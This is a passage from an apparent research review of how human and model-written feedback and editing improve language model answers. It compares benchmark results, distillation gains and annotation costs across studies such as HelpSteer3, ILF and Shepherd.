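| Edit model trained without feedback, no RL | 84.5 (83.1–85.9) | 67.4 | 9.14 |

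The 12.4-point gain for Llama 3.3 on Arena Hard is far outside the margin of error. Nemotron's two-point gain is less certain because the intervals overlap, but a paired comparison would be more sensitive, since both systems answered the same prompts.

The gain was even larger for Google's Gemma 2 27B, which rose from 47.5 to 76.2. After editing, Gemma and Llama 3.3 scored about the same, so the result seems to depend more on the editor than on the model that wrote the draft. Nemotron already scored about ten points higher than that before editing. To the method's credit, critics built on the weaker Llama 3.3 didn't lower Nemotron's score, but they didn't raise it much either.

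Prompting Nemotron to criticise and edit its own responses left its score about the same on Arena Hard, a benchmark of hard prompts. Using the trained feedback model gave 85.4, and using the trained edit model as well gave 87.0. The score rose with each step, but each increase was smaller than the margin of error.

The version without feedback best shows how much written criticism helps. Its edit model was trained on the same human edits with the feedback deleted, which makes it direct refinement. The fair comparison is with the feedback version before RL. Feedback raised the Arena Hard score by 1.9 points, from 84.5 to 86.4, and made no difference on MT Bench. On AlpacaEval, the version without feedback scored three points higher, and the full system did worse than every other revision method. Wang and colleagues conclude that only difficult questions need targeted criticism.

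Scores barely changed when the editor stopped returning responses unchanged. If it had copied 30% of Arena Hard responses before RL, it edited about 150 more afterward, and the score rose by 0.6 points. The gain may have been small partly because the reward model's training data contained no programming examples.

Length may also help explain the split between easy and hard prompts. Editing made Llama 3.3's responses about 29% longer and Gemma's about 48% longer on MT Bench. Both models gained a lot on Arena Hard, but on AlpacaEval, which corrects for length, Llama gained only 1.9 points and Gemma lost 1.8. Length can't be the full explanation, because Nemotron's responses were the longest of all when it was prompted to edit them itself, yet its Arena Hard score didn't improve.

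The size of the feedback and edit models also mattered. Wang and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter versions on the same human data, without RL. These lowered Llama 3.1 8B's Arena Hard score from 18.3 to 15.8 and Nemotron's from 85.0 to 83.9. The 70B versions raised Llama 3.1 8B's score to 34.0. This fits the earlier results on small models, and human feedback does not seem to make up for a weak edit model.

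### More drafts, more feedback, more edits

For comparison, best-of-16 with a general-purpose reward model raised Nemotron's Arena Hard score to 88.5. Even best-of-2 scored 86.4, close to the 87.0 of the basic feedback system.

The feedback system also improves with more sampling. Running all 16 responses through the feedback and edit models and choosing the best edit raised the score to 90.2. Much of the sampled feedback was useless to an editor because it only described the response, so the team also sampled more of it and ranked it by how many words such as "however", "lack" and "improve" it contained. Increasing the number of useful pieces of feedback from about two to 16 raised the score from 87.0 to 89.0. With eight initial responses and 16 useful pieces of feedback for each, the system reached 91.0 (90.0–92.2). Replacing the reward model with a newer selector raised this to 92.7 (91.5–93.6).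 The team didn't use the newer selector for best-of-16, so its score of 88.5 should be compared with 91.0.

Wang and colleagues estimate that the scaled system generates about 16 times as many tokens as a single response, similar to best-of-16. This seems to count only the eight initial responses and their eight edits. For each response, the system also samples 64 pieces of feedback to get 16 useful ones, which adds up to 512 pieces for eight responses. Human feedback averaged 438 characters. If the model's feedback is about as long, the 512 pieces total roughly 224,000 characters, as much text as 100 of Nemotron's MT Bench responses, so best-of-100 would be a fairer comparison. The system can write all the feedback in parallel, so it is at least quick to produce.

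In-house annotators also compared the scaled system's responses with Nemotron's single responses on 50 general prompts, with three annotators per prompt. Six prompts were excluded because at least one annotator judged both responses invalid. Of the other 44, the scaled system was better on 16, worse on 7 and about the same on 21. If neither system were better, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time. Most of the improvements were slight. The annotators mainly credited better factual accuracy, coherence and conciseness, which is some evidence that the gains don't come only from longer responses. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback, because best-of-16 might also have beaten a single response.

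### How much of the gain fits into the first answer?

The HelpSteer3 comparisons don't meet the fair-start rule, because separate models did the correcting and only those models had been trained on the new feedback and edits. The results show that a trained critic and editor can improve another model's responses, but they provide less evidence about whether a model can correct itself.

Wang and colleagues provide part of the missing comparison through distillation, which means training a model on another system's outputs. They ran the scaled system on about 22,000 prompts, with Nemotron writing the initial responses, then fine-tuned three models to produce the final edits in one pass, without feedback or revision.

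| Model | Arena Hard before | Arena Hard after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.4 | 88.8 |
| Nemotron 70B | 85.0 | 88.4 |

After distillation, Llama 3.3 scored 14 points higher in one pass than it had with the basic feedback and edit models. Some of this gain comes from Nemotron rather than the feedback, because Nemotron wrote the first drafts of the training responses and was already 22.6 points ahead of Llama. Fine-tuning Llama on Nemotron's unedited responses would show how much Nemotron contributed.

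Nemotron's own result is easier to interpret because it had no stronger model to learn from. Its first answers improved by 3.4 points, more than with the basic feedback system and about the same as with best-of-16. The scaled system scored 92.7, still 4.3 points above the distilled model. Part of that lead comes from sampling and selection, so criticising and editing at the time of use probably adds less than 4.3 points. Running the feedback and edit models on the distilled Nemotron's responses would directly measure how much they add.

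NVIDIA used the system in much this way for its next family of open models. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes how feedback, edit and selection models improved responses to 20,000 prompts, which then went into the SFT data. But chat of every kind made up only 0.12% of that data, and the big improvement on Arena Hard came later, from two rounds of RL that used a reward model and no written feedback. Those rounds raised the 49-billion-parameter model's score from 69.1 to 88.1.

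The same report gives Llama 3.3 70B an Arena Hard score of 72.9, while another NVIDIA paper gives it 62.4. This 10.5-point difference is nearly as large as the gain from feedback and editing, so scores from different papers are not safe to compare.

### Stronger models and harder tests

The 92.7 was the best Arena Hard score as of March 2025, though DeepSeek R1's 92.3 was within its margin of error. It is no longer a frontier result, and researchers have since moved to a harder version of the benchmark, which was the most difficult English test for every model evaluated in *JudgeArena* (2026). Nemotron 70B was level with another open model, Athene-V2-Chat, on the original benchmark in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* data. Athene scored only 14.3% on the new version's hard prompts in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Wang and colleagues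 also note that their prompts predate April 2024 and that users' questions have become more complex since.

Later studies suggest that stronger models still need help finding their flaws. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law essays and the humanities. A response passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, which averages ten items. The table shows pass rates for the first response and after four rounds of revision.

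| Model | First response | Revised without help | Revised with failed items listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |

Gemini reached 75.8% when it received the full checklist without being told which items it had failed. Models given only half of the feedback fixed the flaws it covered and mostly missed the others. There were exceptions in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points without help.

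These figures are an upper limit on what criticism can achieve, because the feedback came from the same checklist used to grade the responses. The first prompt also left out the checklist, which is the flaw Huang and colleagues found in the word-list experiment. A real critic has to find the problems without a grading checklist, as the HelpSteer3 feedback model did.

The wording of the feedback and the extra attempt both matter. In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), models translated English into formal logic about events over time. Specific feedback beat a bare instruction to try again by 9.6 to 26.5 percentage points, with the same number of attempts. That task has right answers, but on open-ended tasks it is harder to measure whether feedback worked.

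Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether model judges detect when feedback has worked. They planted errors in responses to prompts from the newer Arena Hard and asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the responses. It fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as judge, preferred the revision made without feedback in 37.8% of comparisons and the one made with feedback in 27.2%, with the rest ties.

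Some of those preferences may be reasonable, since a model that fixes the error on its own may also improve other things. So Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked only at cases where the revision with feedback had fixed the error and the other had not. The judge picked the fixed response just 54.6% of the time. When it compared the original responses with the corrupted ones, it preferred the original in at least 96.6% of cases. The judge was apparently worse at noticing an error when the two responses also differed in style and detail.

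The feedback here was unrealistically good, because the model that inserted each error also wrote the feedback about it. On real users' complaints, Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of issues when given feedback and 70% without it, but the automatic check used to produce those figures was a poor match for a human annotator's judgments.

If the GPT-4 judges in the HelpSteer3 experiments had the same weakness, the 1.9 points that feedback added on Arena Hard may be an underestimate, and judging errors may explain some of its poor results on AlpacaEval. A larger human comparison of edits made with and without feedback would test this, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried a small one and found that people struggled too, because the responses were long and differed little.

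## How much does human-written feedback cost?

Most systems that learned by imitation to write feedback trained on tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, but people wrote only some of those examples. The table below combines four training sets from the survey by Kamoi and colleagues with NVIDIA's later HelpSteer3. Of the systems not yet mentioned, SelFee is a chatbot that revises its own replies, Volcano answers questions about images, and REFINER criticises a larger model's reasoning.

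| Training set | Tasks | Feedback examples | Who or what wrote the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2022 study | Summaries on one topic | 100,000 | People |
| SelFee | General chatbot requests | 178,000 | ChatGPT |
| Volcano | Questions about images | 274,000 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| REFINER | Maths, logic, moral stories | 20,000–30,000 | Synthetic, built around wrong answers |
| HelpSteer3 | General chatbot requests | About 245,000 | People |

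The HelpSteer3 figure is an estimate. Wang and colleagues kept three pieces of feedback for each of 81,642 responses, or about 245,000 in total, and the length of their training run is roughly consistent with that total.

SelFee and Volcano copied a stronger model, but Kamoi and colleagues point out that developers of the strongest models have no better model to copy. Those developers would need people to write feedback on a similar scale.

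### What the 100,000 examples were

Saunders and colleagues' training data contained 34,471 written critiques, not the 100,000 that the survey's figure might suggest. Of these, 15,277 were for topic-based summarisation and 19,194 were for other question-answering and summarisation tasks. The topic-based summarisation data also included 14,323 rewrites, 31,279 yes-or-no labels for whether a summary had a flaw, and 41,724 for whether a critique was helpful. Together with the 15,277 critiques, these add up to 102,603, which is probably where the survey's number comes from, though this is inferred from the totals.

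About 71% of the 102,603 examples were yes-or-no judgements, which are much cheaper than critiques. The labels for flawed summaries came with the critiques at no extra cost. Labellers judged the helpfulness of 8 to 16 model critiques per answer, so they had to read only about 2,600 to 5,200 answers to make 41,724 judgements.

### The price of one critique

Two 2023 studies with several authors in common report prices for written feedback. Both used annotators supplied by the company Surge AI.

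Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, paid people an average of $23 per sample to criticise and repair short Python programs. One program was supposed to add up the three lowest positive numbers in a list, but it also counted zero and negative numbers. The annotator explained the mistake and fixed it with one extra line. Samples took an average of 27 minutes, but the fastest tenth took four minutes or less and the slowest tenth took 43 or more. Harder code would probably cost more, because these were beginners' exercises and the instructions told workers to choose a program that looked easy to fix.

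Summaries were cheaper to annotate. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) asked each annotator to compare two summaries of a Reddit post, name the worst shortcoming of a third, and write an ideal summary of at most 48 tokens. The dataset and the human evaluations of the trained models cost $40,000 in total. That is $8 for each of the 5,000 training samples, or $6.25 per sample if the 1,398 development and test samples are included. Annotation alone cost less, because the total includes the evaluations.

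For realistic code, the best evidence on cost is a time rather than a price. In the study by McAleese and colleagues, contractors took a median of about 50 minutes per review, and they could run the code and consult manuals.

Simpler judgements cost far less. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) paid people to label TikTok comments for hate speech, and *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) had people judge whether "they" referred to one person or several. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) used the crowdworker bill from an earlier study to estimate the cost of asking which of two chatbot responses is better.

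| One unit of human work | Price | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label for a TikTok comment | $0.08 | About 19 seconds | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |
| Judgement about "they" | $0.41 (crowdworkers) or $0.69 (students) | – | *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* |
| Choice between two responses | $1.30 | – | Banerjee and colleagues |
| Comparison, critique and ideal summary | Up to $8 | – | Scheurer and colleagues |
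| Critique and repair of a short program | $23 | 27 minutes (mean) | Chen and colleagues |
| Critique of a ChatGPT coding answer | – | 50 minutes (median) | McAleese and colleagues |

A code critique with a repair costs nearly 300 times as much as a hate-speech label, mostly because it takes longer to produce. The programmers who wrote the critiques and repairs earned about $51 an hour, roughly four times as much as the people who labelled comments, but each sample took them more than 80 times as long. Critiques would therefore still be far more expensive than labels if the programmers were paid less per hour.

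### An estimate for 100,000 samples

At $23 and 27 minutes per sample, collecting 100,000 samples, each with a human critique and correction, would cost $2.3 million and take 45,000 hours, or about 22 years of full-time work for one person. At the summary price of $8 or less per sample, it would cost up to $800,000.

This estimate assumes that the price per sample stays the same at about 500 times the size of the code study, which kept only 195 samples. It also assumes that one person handles each sample, that every sample is usable, and that the developer's own staff write the instructions and check the work for free.

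The 2022 summarisation data would cost much less, because it contained far fewer critiques. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) uses an estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 for an ordinary human annotation. The 102,603 examples come to about $164,000 at $8 for each critique and its rewrite, $1 for each helpfulness judgement and nothing for the labels that came free. This is a rough estimate of what OpenAI spent, because it paid its labellers by the hour.

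Expert pay in 2025 and 2026 suggests higher costs for difficult tasks. *AI Training Coding Jobs* (AITraining.jobs, 2026), a page on a commercial job board, lists a median of $60 an hour for coding work in early December 2026, with a typical range of $35 to $140. Mercor, which recruits experts to train AI systems, offers experts in various fields $50 to $140 in its *Expert Model Trainer* advertisement. The company claims an average of $86 an hour, according to Fortune (2026), although its listings run from $10 for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models.

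None of these rates is specifically for writing critiques, but they show what the same people could earn for similar work. The table gives the cost of the 50-minute code review at three of these rates.

| 100,000 samples | Basis | Cost | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with critique and ideal answer | Up to $8 each | Up to $0.8 million | – |
| Short programs with critique and repair | $23 and 27 minutes each | $2.3 million | 45,000 |
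| Long critiques, median coding pay | 50 minutes at $60 an hour | $5.0 million | 83,000 |
| Long critiques, Mercor's average pay | 50 minutes at $86 an hour | $7.2 million | 83,000 |
| Long critiques, former bankers' pay | 50 minutes at $150 an hour | $12.5 million | 83,000 |

The figures in the last three rows are probably too low. They use a median time in place of the average, which a few very long reviews would raise. They also exclude corrections and whatever the recruiting company charges on top of wages.

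### What the price per sample leaves out

Discarding unreliable feedback raises the cost of what remains. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators criticise each response, because different people notice different problems. They kept only the feedback from the three whose helpfulness ratings agreed most, since the outliers they inspected tended to be mistaken. With four annotators, this discards a quarter of the feedback and makes each remaining piece a third more expensive; with five, each remaining piece costs two-thirds more. They also dropped responses on which even the closest three disagreed strongly, for instance when one rated a response perfectly helpful and another only slightly helpful.

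Skipping these checks would save money, but one annotator's opinion is not very reliable. In the Reddit study, two annotators chose the same summary in 70% of the comparisons that the researchers checked. OpenAI's 2022 team generally gave 5% of tasks to ten labellers to measure agreement. If all ten labelled each of those tasks, the nine extra labels per task added 45% to the workload, although they may also have been useful for training.

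Editing caused more waste. NVIDIA's vendors gave the feedback to separate annotators for editing, and at first these editors often followed their own opinions instead. The researchers inspected these disagreements and found that the feedback writers were right much more often. The editors had a reason to disagree, because accepting a serious criticism meant more work. Deleting text is also easier than writing it, and the bad edits shortened responses by an average of 122 characters, while the good ones lengthened them by an average of 33.

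At least 3,274 responses needed a second edit, counting only those later used to train the reward model. That equals 54% of the general and science responses in the final set of edits, so budgeting for one edit per response would have greatly underestimated the cost.

In the code study, Chen and colleagues similarly kept a sample only if the repaired program passed every test, the edit wasn't too large, and they had confirmed that the feedback was correct. If one sample in three had been rejected, the price per usable sample would have risen from $23 to $34.50, not counting the authors' own time.

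Specialists made up a large part of HelpSteer3's workforce. Annotators needed relevant qualifications, such as a degree for science tasks or software engineering experience for coding tasks. Science, coding and multilingual tasks together accounted for 54% of the responses with feedback and 67% of those with edits. The vendors recruited more than 7,000 people in over 80 countries. Annotators in the United States accounted for 57% of the general feedback, while annotators in Mexico accounted for 44% of the general edits. One vendor, Scale AI, set pay according to the project, the skills it needed and the local cost of living, so a single price per sample would hide differences between tasks and countries.

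A large workforce is also expensive to recruit and train. At three to five pieces of feedback per response, HelpSteer3's annotators wrote an average of roughly 35 to 58 pieces each, not counting edits or the responses that the team dropped. For *HelpSteer* (2023), NVIDIA's first dataset in the series, about 200 annotators produced 37,120 samples, or roughly 186 each. They gave ratings rather than critiques, and at least two people reviewed every annotation. HelpSteer3's larger workforce had to learn a harder task, and the cost of training each annotator was spread over fewer samples.

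Cheap annotators can be poor value if they are poorly vetted. In the study of "they", local students cost about two-thirds more than crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English, but the students were more accurate.

Feedback also goes out of date faster than reference answers do, so a developer who wants critiques of its current model's errors has to keep paying for new ones. The explanation of the Python bug above describes a mistake by one small model from 2022. A newer model may never make that mistake, but the correct program is still correct. Chen and colleagues note that their method needs new feedback for each new combination of model and task, although training on one dataset might help with similar ones. HelpSteer3 covers a wider range of mistakes because it used responses from many models of different sizes, but all of those models were available by 2024.

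### Is the limit money, expertise or time?

Annotation costs far more than the fine-tuning it supports. *Balancing the Budget* fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 maths problems in about an hour, using a GPU that rented for $1.75 an hour. At that rate, 100,000 examples would cost $17.50. Training was cheap partly because the method trained only a small set of added weights and the examples were short. Even if a larger model and longer texts made training a thousand times more expensive, it would cost $17,500, about 2% of the $800,000 estimate for summaries.

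Model-written data is similarly cheap. *Balancing the Budget* puts the cost of a language model's annotation at $0.001 to $0.01, so 100,000 would cost $100 to $1,000. Long critiques would cost more, but human feedback is still so much more expensive that it has to be much better, or do something model feedback can't, to justify its price.

Banerjee and colleagues compared examples in which a person chose the better of two responses with synthetic ones, in which a model chose. For $1,000, a developer gets 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones. When they fine-tuned three small open models, human data never did better than synthetic data at equal cost. On general helpfulness, human data became competitive only at $13,000, where it beat the best result from synthetic data for two of the three models. On summarisation, it still did worse at that budget. The study priced a human example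 at $1.30, which is almost certainly too low for HelpSteer3, one of the datasets used, so the real comparison is probably worse for human data. The study didn't test written critiques, which could teach more per example and would need to, because $13,000 buys only about 565 code critiques at $23 each, or 1,625 summary critiques at $8.

Money is the main limit for a university group. The $40,000 summary dataset is a substantial research expense, and most groups could not afford one 20 times larger.

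A leading AI company can afford the sums in these estimates. Mercor, one supplier, says it pays experts about $2 million a day, so $2.3 million is little more than what it pays them in one day. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that another supplier, Handshake, has reached nearly $1 billion in annualised revenue from AI training, up from $550 million.

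Human feedback also looks expensive because developers pay so little for the rest of their training text. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates what it would have cost to pay people to write the training data of 64 language models. The estimate was at least ten times the cost of the training run for every model, and 300 times for GPT-4. Commissioned feedback is an exception because developers almost never pay people for the text they train on.

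Expertise is harder for these companies to buy than hours of work. A workforce of 7,000 qualified people could finish 45,000 hours of work in less than seven hours each. But McAleese and colleagues found that experienced Python programmers sometimes lacked the knowledge to review a particular answer, for instance because they didn't know the library it used. This partly explains the bugs they missed. As models improve, fewer people can find their remaining mistakes, and those people have other well-paid work.

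Calendar time matters too, because models change while people are still writing feedback on them. OpenAI collected critique ratings for that study over several months and many versions of the models. It also asked contractors to plant bugs that its current critic missed, and it replaced that critic twice during that time. Much of the data therefore targeted the weaknesses of models that OpenAI had already replaced.

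Cost also affects which tasks receive feedback. HelpSteer3 skipped prompts over 4,000 words and those needing responses over 2,000 words, because its vendor contracts didn't cover that much effort. In NVIDIA's own tests, written feedback helped only on the hardest benchmark, so the skipped tasks may include some where it would have helped most.

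## Can a few dozen to a few thousand human examples be enough?

Several groups had already trained models on between 44 and 5,000 pieces of human feedback when a 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues described small sets of feedback as unexplored. The survey's checklist recommends that researchers measure the smallest training set that works. The survey cites one of those groups' papers, *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024), but only as an example of feedback that a real system would not have.

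These studies show that a small set of human examples can teach a model to use feedback, and sometimes to give better first answers. There is much less evidence that it can teach a model to write accurate feedback on its own errors.

### Imitation learning from language feedback

The 2024 paper combines two experiments from 2023, one on code and one on summaries. Both use a method called imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), which for code works like this:

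1. A model answers. Asked for a function that adds up every other number in a list, it writes one that adds up all of them.
2. A person explains the mistake and says how to fix it.
3. A refinement model receives the task, the faulty program and the feedback, and writes several repaired programs.
4. A filter keeps a repair that passes the tests.
5. The original model trains to write that repaired program from the task description alone.

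The finished model receives no feedback and never revises anything, so this is not self-correction under the survey's definition.

The researchers derive the last step from a more general goal. Suppose a reward R(x, y) measures how good an answer y is for an input x. The ideal model would give each answer the probability

p\*(y | x) ∝ exp(β R(x, y))

where ∝ means "proportional to" and β sets how strongly the model prefers better answers. To bring the real model's probabilities p close to the ideal ones, training would minimise

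loss = −Σ p\*(y | x) log p(y | x), summed over every possible answer y

There are too many possible answers to sum over, and the ideal model doesn't exist, so it can't be sampled. ILF therefore uses importance sampling, which draws answers from another distribution q and weights each one by p\*/q to compensate. If q produces an answer twice as often as the ideal model would, that answer counts half as much. Here q is the distribution produced by the first three steps, which are a model's answer, a person's feedback and a revision.

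Calculating q exactly would require adding up every initial response the model might have given and every comment a person might have made on it. The researchers instead assume that q is the same for all refinements, on the grounds that good human feedback makes them all good. The weights then depend only on the reward. If two refinements score 0.9 and 0.8, a β of 1 gives them weights of 52% and 48%, while a β of 50 gives the better one over 99%. ILF lets β grow without limit, so the best refinement takes all the weight:

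ILF loss = −log p(y_best | x)

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the best refinement. The training objective has no separate term for the human feedback, which affects only the set of candidate refinements.

The assumption about q is doubtful because a refinement model is much more likely to write some texts than others. These differences don't matter when a single refinement has the top score, because an unlimited β outweighs them. But all programs that pass their tests have the same score, so correct weights would favour the ones the refinement model rarely writes. The code experiment instead picks a passing program at random, which favours the ones the model writes often. The researchers also claim that ILF has an advantage over reinforcement learning because it teaches a diverse range of good outputs, but an unlimited β undercuts this by leaving only the top-scoring outputs in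 the target.

### The code experiment

Chen and colleagues tested ILF on MBPP, a set of 974 beginners' Python tasks, using CodeGen-Mono, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters. The model wrote 30 programs for each task, and all 30 failed on 321 of the tasks. For each of these tasks, annotators picked one of ten failed programs, explained what was wrong with it in one to four sentences without writing out code, and then made the smallest repair that worked. They could skip a task if no program was easy to fix. After quality checks, 195 examples remained.

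The researchers first tested whether the model could use the feedback without training. With a worked example in the prompt, 2.0% of its repairs passed every test. This fell to 0.4% when the researchers shuffled the feedback so that it belonged to other programs, so the model was using the content of the feedback, but only barely. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model on 44 examples. On 128 other tasks, 19% of its repairs passed, and in 30 attempts it repaired at least one program for 78 of the tasks. The shuffling test covered only the untrained model, so some of the improvement may come from learning to make small repairs in general rather than from using the feedback.

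The 78 repairs became the training data for the final model. The table shows how often its programs passed on 100 new tasks, alongside results for the same model trained on other data for the same training tasks.

| Training data | One program passes (%) | At least one of ten passes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 59 |
| Reference programs supplied with MBPP | 22 | 63 |
| Repairs written by people | 33 | 68 |
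| Repairs by the trained model, from human feedback (ILF) | 36 | 68 |
| Feedback and repairs by InstructGPT, one worked example | 19 | 55 |
| Feedback and repairs by InstructGPT, two worked examples | 25 | 59 |

The abstract of the 2024 paper reports an improvement from 22% to 36%. The 22% is the score of the model trained on the reference programs, which did worse than the untrained model. The gain over the untrained model is ten points.

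Oddly, training on correct reference programs made the model worse. Chen and colleagues suspect that these programs were too unlike the model's own code. More of the reference programs than the repairs had a very low probability under CodeGen. A repair changes only a few lines of the model's own program, so training on repairs needs smaller changes to the model's weights.

With only 100 test tasks, small differences in the table mean little. If each task counted as a single pass or fail, the 95% margin around 36% would be about nine points. Averaging 30 programs per task and comparing models on the same tasks both narrow it, but the three-point lead over human repairs could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write repairs from the same human feedback, using two worked examples and no training. The final model scored 34% with GPT-3.5's repairs and 32% with GPT-4's.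 GPT-4 writes much better code than CodeGen, so either differences of this size are noise or repairs in the model's own style help more than GPT-4's skill. With either GPT model writing the repairs, the 44 examples used to train the refinement model were optional.

The researchers count 122 pieces of feedback, including 44 used to train the refinement model and 78 that led to successful repairs. But people had to write feedback for all 128 tasks to get those 78, so the total is 172. Even at $23 each, they would cost less than $4,000.

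The unit tests helped make so little data effective by removing the repairs that failed, about four in five, without any human judgement. Summaries and essays have no such filter. The tests don't explain the whole gain, because InstructGPT's repairs were filtered the same way and produced 25% at best. Feedback from InstructGPT on up to 200 tasks brought modest improvements but never matched the human feedback. The mistakes were also deliberately easy, and repairs passed less often when the feedback covered more bugs.

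The results lack a useful comparison with CodeGen fine-tuned on its own correct programs, which would have required no annotation. The model had already solved about two thirds of the MBPP tasks at least once in 30 attempts. Without this comparison, it is hard to know how much of the ten-point gain depended on human annotation.

### The summarisation experiment

To select refined summaries of Reddit posts, Scheurer and colleagues used a language model instead of unit tests. The initial summaries came from FeedME, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. An annotator named the most important flaw in each summary, and FeedME wrote five refinements. The team then prompted FeedME with five differently worded questions about whether each refinement incorporated the feedback, and kept the one with the highest average probability of "yes". They fine-tuned the original GPT-3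 on the selected refinements because OpenAI didn't let customers fine-tune FeedME.

People compared the results with human-written summaries of 698 new posts. With 5,000 training examples, the win rates and their standard errors were as follows:

| Model | Wins against human summaries (%) |
|---|---|
| FeedME, no further training | 22.5 ± 1.6 |
| GPT-3 trained on FeedME's initial summaries | 27.3 ± 1.7 |
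| GPT-3 trained on human-written summaries | 28.9 ± 1.7 |
| GPT-3 trained on refinements (ILF) | 31.3 ± 1.7 |

ILF beat FeedME by 8.8 points, but training on FeedME's unrevised summaries, without feedback, already added 4.8. Feedback and refinement account for the other 4.0 points, about 1.7 standard errors if the scores are independent. ILF's lead over training on human-written summaries is only one standard error, although ILF also led at the two smaller training set sizes, 100 and 1,000.

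One hundred examples were not enough here, since ILF only tied with training on the initial summaries and did worse than FeedME. ILF had beaten FeedME with 100 examples in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, but they had written the feedback themselves and often spelled out what the new summary should contain. Scheurer and colleagues think the more varied feedback from hired annotators may explain the difference. If so, the number of examples needed depends heavily on who writes them.

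People preferred FeedME's refinements to the initial summaries 59.4% of the time when it had received no feedback, 63.9% when it had, and 69.1% when the scorer also picked the best of five. The largest gain came from simply asking for a better summary, and selection added about as much as feedback. OpenAI's 2022 study had found much the same. Feedback did change what the model fixed, as the refinements dealt with the annotator's main complaint 49.6% of the time with feedback and 30.8% without. Length may also explain some of the preference. In a separate test of ways to choose among the five, the longest refinement beat a random one 65.0% of the time, while the scorer's choice did so only 56.0% of the time.

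The team also trained a reward model on the annotators' choices between pairs of summaries and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from FeedME. This method beat every fine-tuned model at every training size, but it required generating 64 summaries for each one used. In a separate evaluation, the best of 64 summaries from the ILF model won against the human summaries 50.8% of the time, so written feedback and pairwise choices seem to complement each other.

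### Using feedback and writing it

No model in either ILF experiment learned to write feedback. The refinement model repaired 19% of programs when a person told it what was wrong, and the final models worked without human feedback but did not revise their output. Kamoi and colleagues had identified writing reliable feedback as the bottleneck, and in both experiments people wrote it.

Using feedback and writing it probably require different amounts of data. A model that is told to take every second number before adding them up has to turn an instruction into code, which it has largely learned to do already, so a few dozen examples can show it what is wanted. To write that instruction itself, the model has to notice that its program doesn't do what the task asks, and a model that could notice this reliably would often have written the right program in the first place. A few hundred examples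 may change a model's habits, but they are unlikely to supply knowledge it lacks.

A model needs some ability just to use feedback. Scheurer and colleagues asked untrained GPT-3 models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence and leave the rest alone. The 1-billion-parameter model succeeded 1.7% of the time, the 6.7-billion model 8.2%, and the 175-billion model 38.5%. This makes the result from the 44 code examples impressive, because the model trained on them had only 6.1 billion parameters.

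### Shepherd's 1,317 commissioned critiques

Training a model to write the criticism is a more relevant test. *Shepherd* (Wang, Yu and colleagues at Meta, 2023) did this with LLaMA-7B and about 8,000 critiques. The team commissioned 1,317 of them, at a quoted $8 each, and took the rest from Stack Exchange and 16 Reddit forums.

In the forum data, a post served as the question, a comment as the answer and a reply to the comment as the critique. The team looked for replies that contained phrases such as "wrong" or "you're right", and for replies after which the author edited the answer. A critique that alleged an error also needed more votes than the answer it criticised. The team found the forum critiques more informative and varied than the commissioned ones, but less formal. One complaint about support for a web feature ends with "Someone pls kill IE." A typical commissioned critique calmly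 points out that a recipe for modelling clay lists "baking power" where it needs baking soda.

Human judges preferred Shepherd's critiques to SelFee's 59.7% of the time. Both started from the same LLaMA model, so the 8,000 well-chosen human critiques used to train Shepherd worked better than the 178,000 ChatGPT examples used to train SelFee. Against ChatGPT itself, Shepherd's win rate was 49.6%.

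But an appealing critique can still be wrong. The judges also rated each critique from 1 to 7, giving a 2 if it called a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. Shepherd received more 7s than ChatGPT, but also more 2s. In one of the paper's examples, the answer is that frogs eat insects and that some species also eat fruit and nectar. Shepherd calls this inaccurate, but its correction, that some species live mainly on plants, is further from the reference answer, "it chomps on insects", than the original was.

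The way the annotators worked may have contributed to these errors. They saw the correct answer next to the one they were criticising, which made their critiques more reliable. Shepherd had to write critiques without the correct answer, so it may have learned to report errors as confidently as the annotators did, but without their justification. The choice of answers may also have contributed, because the team selected or generated many of them to be likely to contain mistakes. The study doesn't test either explanation.

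Wang and colleagues trained their critic, Shepherd, on the full set of forum critiques plus 100, 600 or about 1,300 commissioned ones, and found that it improved with more commissioned critiques. Every version had already learned from thousands of critiques by people, so the experiment doesn't show what 100 could do alone. GPT-4 judged the results, and it was poor at noticing false verdicts. Alpaca, a model that praises almost every answer, got an average of 4.69 from GPT-4 on the 1-to-7 scale but 2.91 from people. The test had Shepherd criticise other people's answers to 52 Reddit questions, and nobody checked whether its critiques led to better revisions.

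### A critic that finds fault with almost everything

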